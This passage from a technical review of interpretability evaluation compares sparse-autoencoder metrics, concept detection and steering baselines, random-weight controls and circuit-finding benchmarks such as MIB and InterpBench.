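For TPP with 10 latents, the smallest reliable difference is larger than the score itself. With 500 latents, TPP seems to do better, but its correlation with true quality was even higher (0.71) on tasks about directions that the SAEs were too small to be expected to learn. When researchers remove 500 latents, SCR ranks the SAEs in nearly the reverse order of their true quality. Even with 10, it scored a perfect dictionary below 11 of the 35 trained ones. Chanin recommends against using either metric. The evidence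 on SCR comes from only 9 to 12 artificial tasks per seed, and SCR's correlation with true quality varied widely between versions of the artificial data. Even so, a metric this sensitive to its settings would be hard to trust.

SAEBench now has a second probing metric, which uses the 113 tasks. With one latent, the smallest difference it can reliably detect is 0.004, compared with 0.035 for the first metric. Chanin attributes the improvement to the larger collection of tasks and a better way of training the probes. The number of tasks probably accounts for the smaller part. If errors are independent between tasks, going from 35 to 113 should reduce the noise by a factor of √(113/35), or about 1.8, but the noise fell by a factor of about 9.

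More tasks were still not enough to rank similar SAEs confidently. The rankings from different metrics had an average correlation of 0.44 across four very different SAEs, but only 0.08 across four Matryoshka SAEs that differed in a single setting. Developers usually compare small variants like these, so a new design that ranks well on one metric may well rank poorly on another.

### Written texts and simple baselines

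Wu and colleagues tested methods on two tasks, detection and steering. In detection, a method decides whether a text contains a concept. In steering, researchers change the model's activations, weights or prompt so that its answers include the concept. A second language model rates each answer from 0 to 2 on how well it includes the concept, how well it follows the instruction and how fluent it is. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a zero on any of them makes the score zero.

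Each concept has 144 training texts, half of which contain it. GPT-4o mini wrote the texts with the concept, and the model under study wrote those without it, so a method might partly detect which model wrote a text rather than whether it contains the concept. The test texts also include harder texts without the concept, in which GPT-4o mini used a related word in a different sense.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
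|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| SAE, latent chosen with labelled texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | |
| SAE, latent chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.426 | |
| Input times gradient | 0.246 | |

The difference in means is the average activation on texts with the concept minus the average on texts without it. The most useful row is the word-count baseline, a classifier that never sees the language model's activations. It reaches 0.914, so a score of 0.94 is weak evidence that a method has found how the model represents a concept.

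The two SAE rows use the same SAEs but choose latents differently. The weaker version takes each concept from an automatic description of a latent and uses that latent. In the stronger version, the researchers chose the latent that best separated the training texts, which closed about 90 per cent of the gap to the difference in means. The weaker version's poor result therefore reflects the descriptions more than the dictionary. Class balance mattered much less. The order of the methods changed little when the researchers added 3,600 negative texts, which left only about 1 per cent of the texts positive.

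Choosing latents by how well they detect a concept did not help with steering. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, report that a different supervised procedure for selecting and labelling latents brings SAEs close to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains few parameters. In the original results, LoRA averaged 0.615 for steering and prompting averaged 0.894, so matching LoRA would be a large improvement but still leave SAEs behind prompting.

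The two attribution methods did worse than guessing, which would give an AUROC of 0.5, but their scores may still contain information. Reversing the sign of every input-times-gradient score would raise its AUROC from 0.246 to 0.754, above the weaker SAE result. Attribution methods measure how each token affects a classifier's output, and the largest or average attribution in a text need not show whether the concept is present. The comparison therefore tests these methods on a task they were not designed for.

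### Chance scores without a list of features

The k/d formula for chance agreement doesn't work for two SAEs, because latent 500 in one doesn't correspond to latent 500 in the other. Even retraining the same design gives a different dictionary. Chanin cites an earlier finding that only about 30 per cent of features recur when the random seed changes. Researchers would have to match the latents before measuring agreement.

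Researchers comparing these methods also have to measure chance performance by experiment. Chanin replaced an SAE's weights with random ones, keeping the average number of active latents about the same, and trained probes on five latents. The trained SAE scored 0.858 and the random one 0.744. If we correct for chance as with top-k agreement, the trained SAE covers (0.858 − 0.744)/(1 − 0.744), or 45 per cent, of the distance from the random score to a perfect one. Assuming a chance score of 0.5 would give 72 per cent.

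The language model also needs a baseline with random weights. Karvonen and colleagues report that probes on the full activations were 94 per cent accurate for a trained model and 84 per cent accurate for the same model with random weights. Much of what a probe can read from the activations is therefore available from the text before the model has learned anything.

In another check, Chanin shuffled the SAE's decoder so that each latent was paired with the wrong direction. The probing score barely moved, from 0.858 to 0.857, because probes read the latents, not the decoder. The score on RAVEL's prompt pairs fell from 0.697 to 0.290. Labelled texts can show whether latents carry information about a concept, but testing whether changing the latents changes what the model does requires an intervention, such as swapping Paris for Tokyo.

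### Circuits and causal variables

Researchers usually test a circuit by keeping its components as they are and replacing the activations of everything else, often with those from a paired prompt. If m measures how strongly the model prefers the right answer, a common score is

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(nothing kept)) / (m(full model) − m(nothing kept))

If the full model scores 4, the circuit scores 3 and a model with everything replaced scores 0, faithfulness is 0.75. According to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), a report on an open competition that used MIB, the circuit track measures the area under the faithfulness curve across circuits of different sizes. This resembles the insertion metric for images, with components in place of pixels.

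Mueller and colleagues found that attribution methods and methods that optimise a mask over the components did best on this track. One such attribution method, attribution patching, estimates the effect of replacing an activation a with its counterpart a′ from the paired prompt:

effect ≈ (a′ − a) × ∂m/∂a

This is input times gradient applied inside the network, with the paired prompt as the reference. Both groups of methods estimate the effect of replacing components or train directly on it, so they have an advantage on a metric that replaces components. This resemblance between method and metric is less of a problem here than in input attribution, because a circuit is supposed to preserve the model's behaviour when everything outside it changes. But the result applies only to the kinds of prompts in the four tasks.

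On the other track, a method transforms activations into units and must find the one that carries a given variable. Distributed alignment search did best, which is unsurprising because it learns where the variable lies from labelled examples, and this training closely resembles the test. SAE latents did no better than the network's own neurons. This comparison is more informative because neither set of units was designed to isolate the variable.

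Entrants in the competition improved on the circuit results by combining several methods and filtering out components whose contributions were unstable. For variables, nonlinear transformations brought substantial gains. These gains need the same check as probes, because a flexible enough transformation might construct the variable from other information in the activations. Applying the transformation to a network with random weights would show how much of the score comes from the transformation alone.

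Nobody knows the true circuits in real language models, so *InterpBench* trains small transformers to carry out known algorithms with specified components. On these networks, ACDC, a method that tests connections by removing them, identified the true circuits substantially better than two versions of subnetwork probing, which learns which parts of the network to mask. ACDC's performance was statistically indistinguishable from that of a version of attribution patching that uses integrated gradients.

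The k/d formula also applies here, because the components are fixed and the answer is known. If a circuit uses 20 connections, then on average half of a random choice of 20 will be correct in a network with 40 connections, but only 1 per cent in a network with 2,000. Small networks can therefore make circuit-finding methods look better than they are.

Each *InterpBench* network also performs only one task, while a language model performs many with the same components. The paper argues, much as Yang and Kim did for pasted objects, that a method that fails on such simple networks will not give faithful results on the most capable language models. A method might also fail because of some peculiarity in the networks' training. Success is weaker evidence than failure, because a method that finds the only circuit in a small network has not had to separate it from others that share its components.
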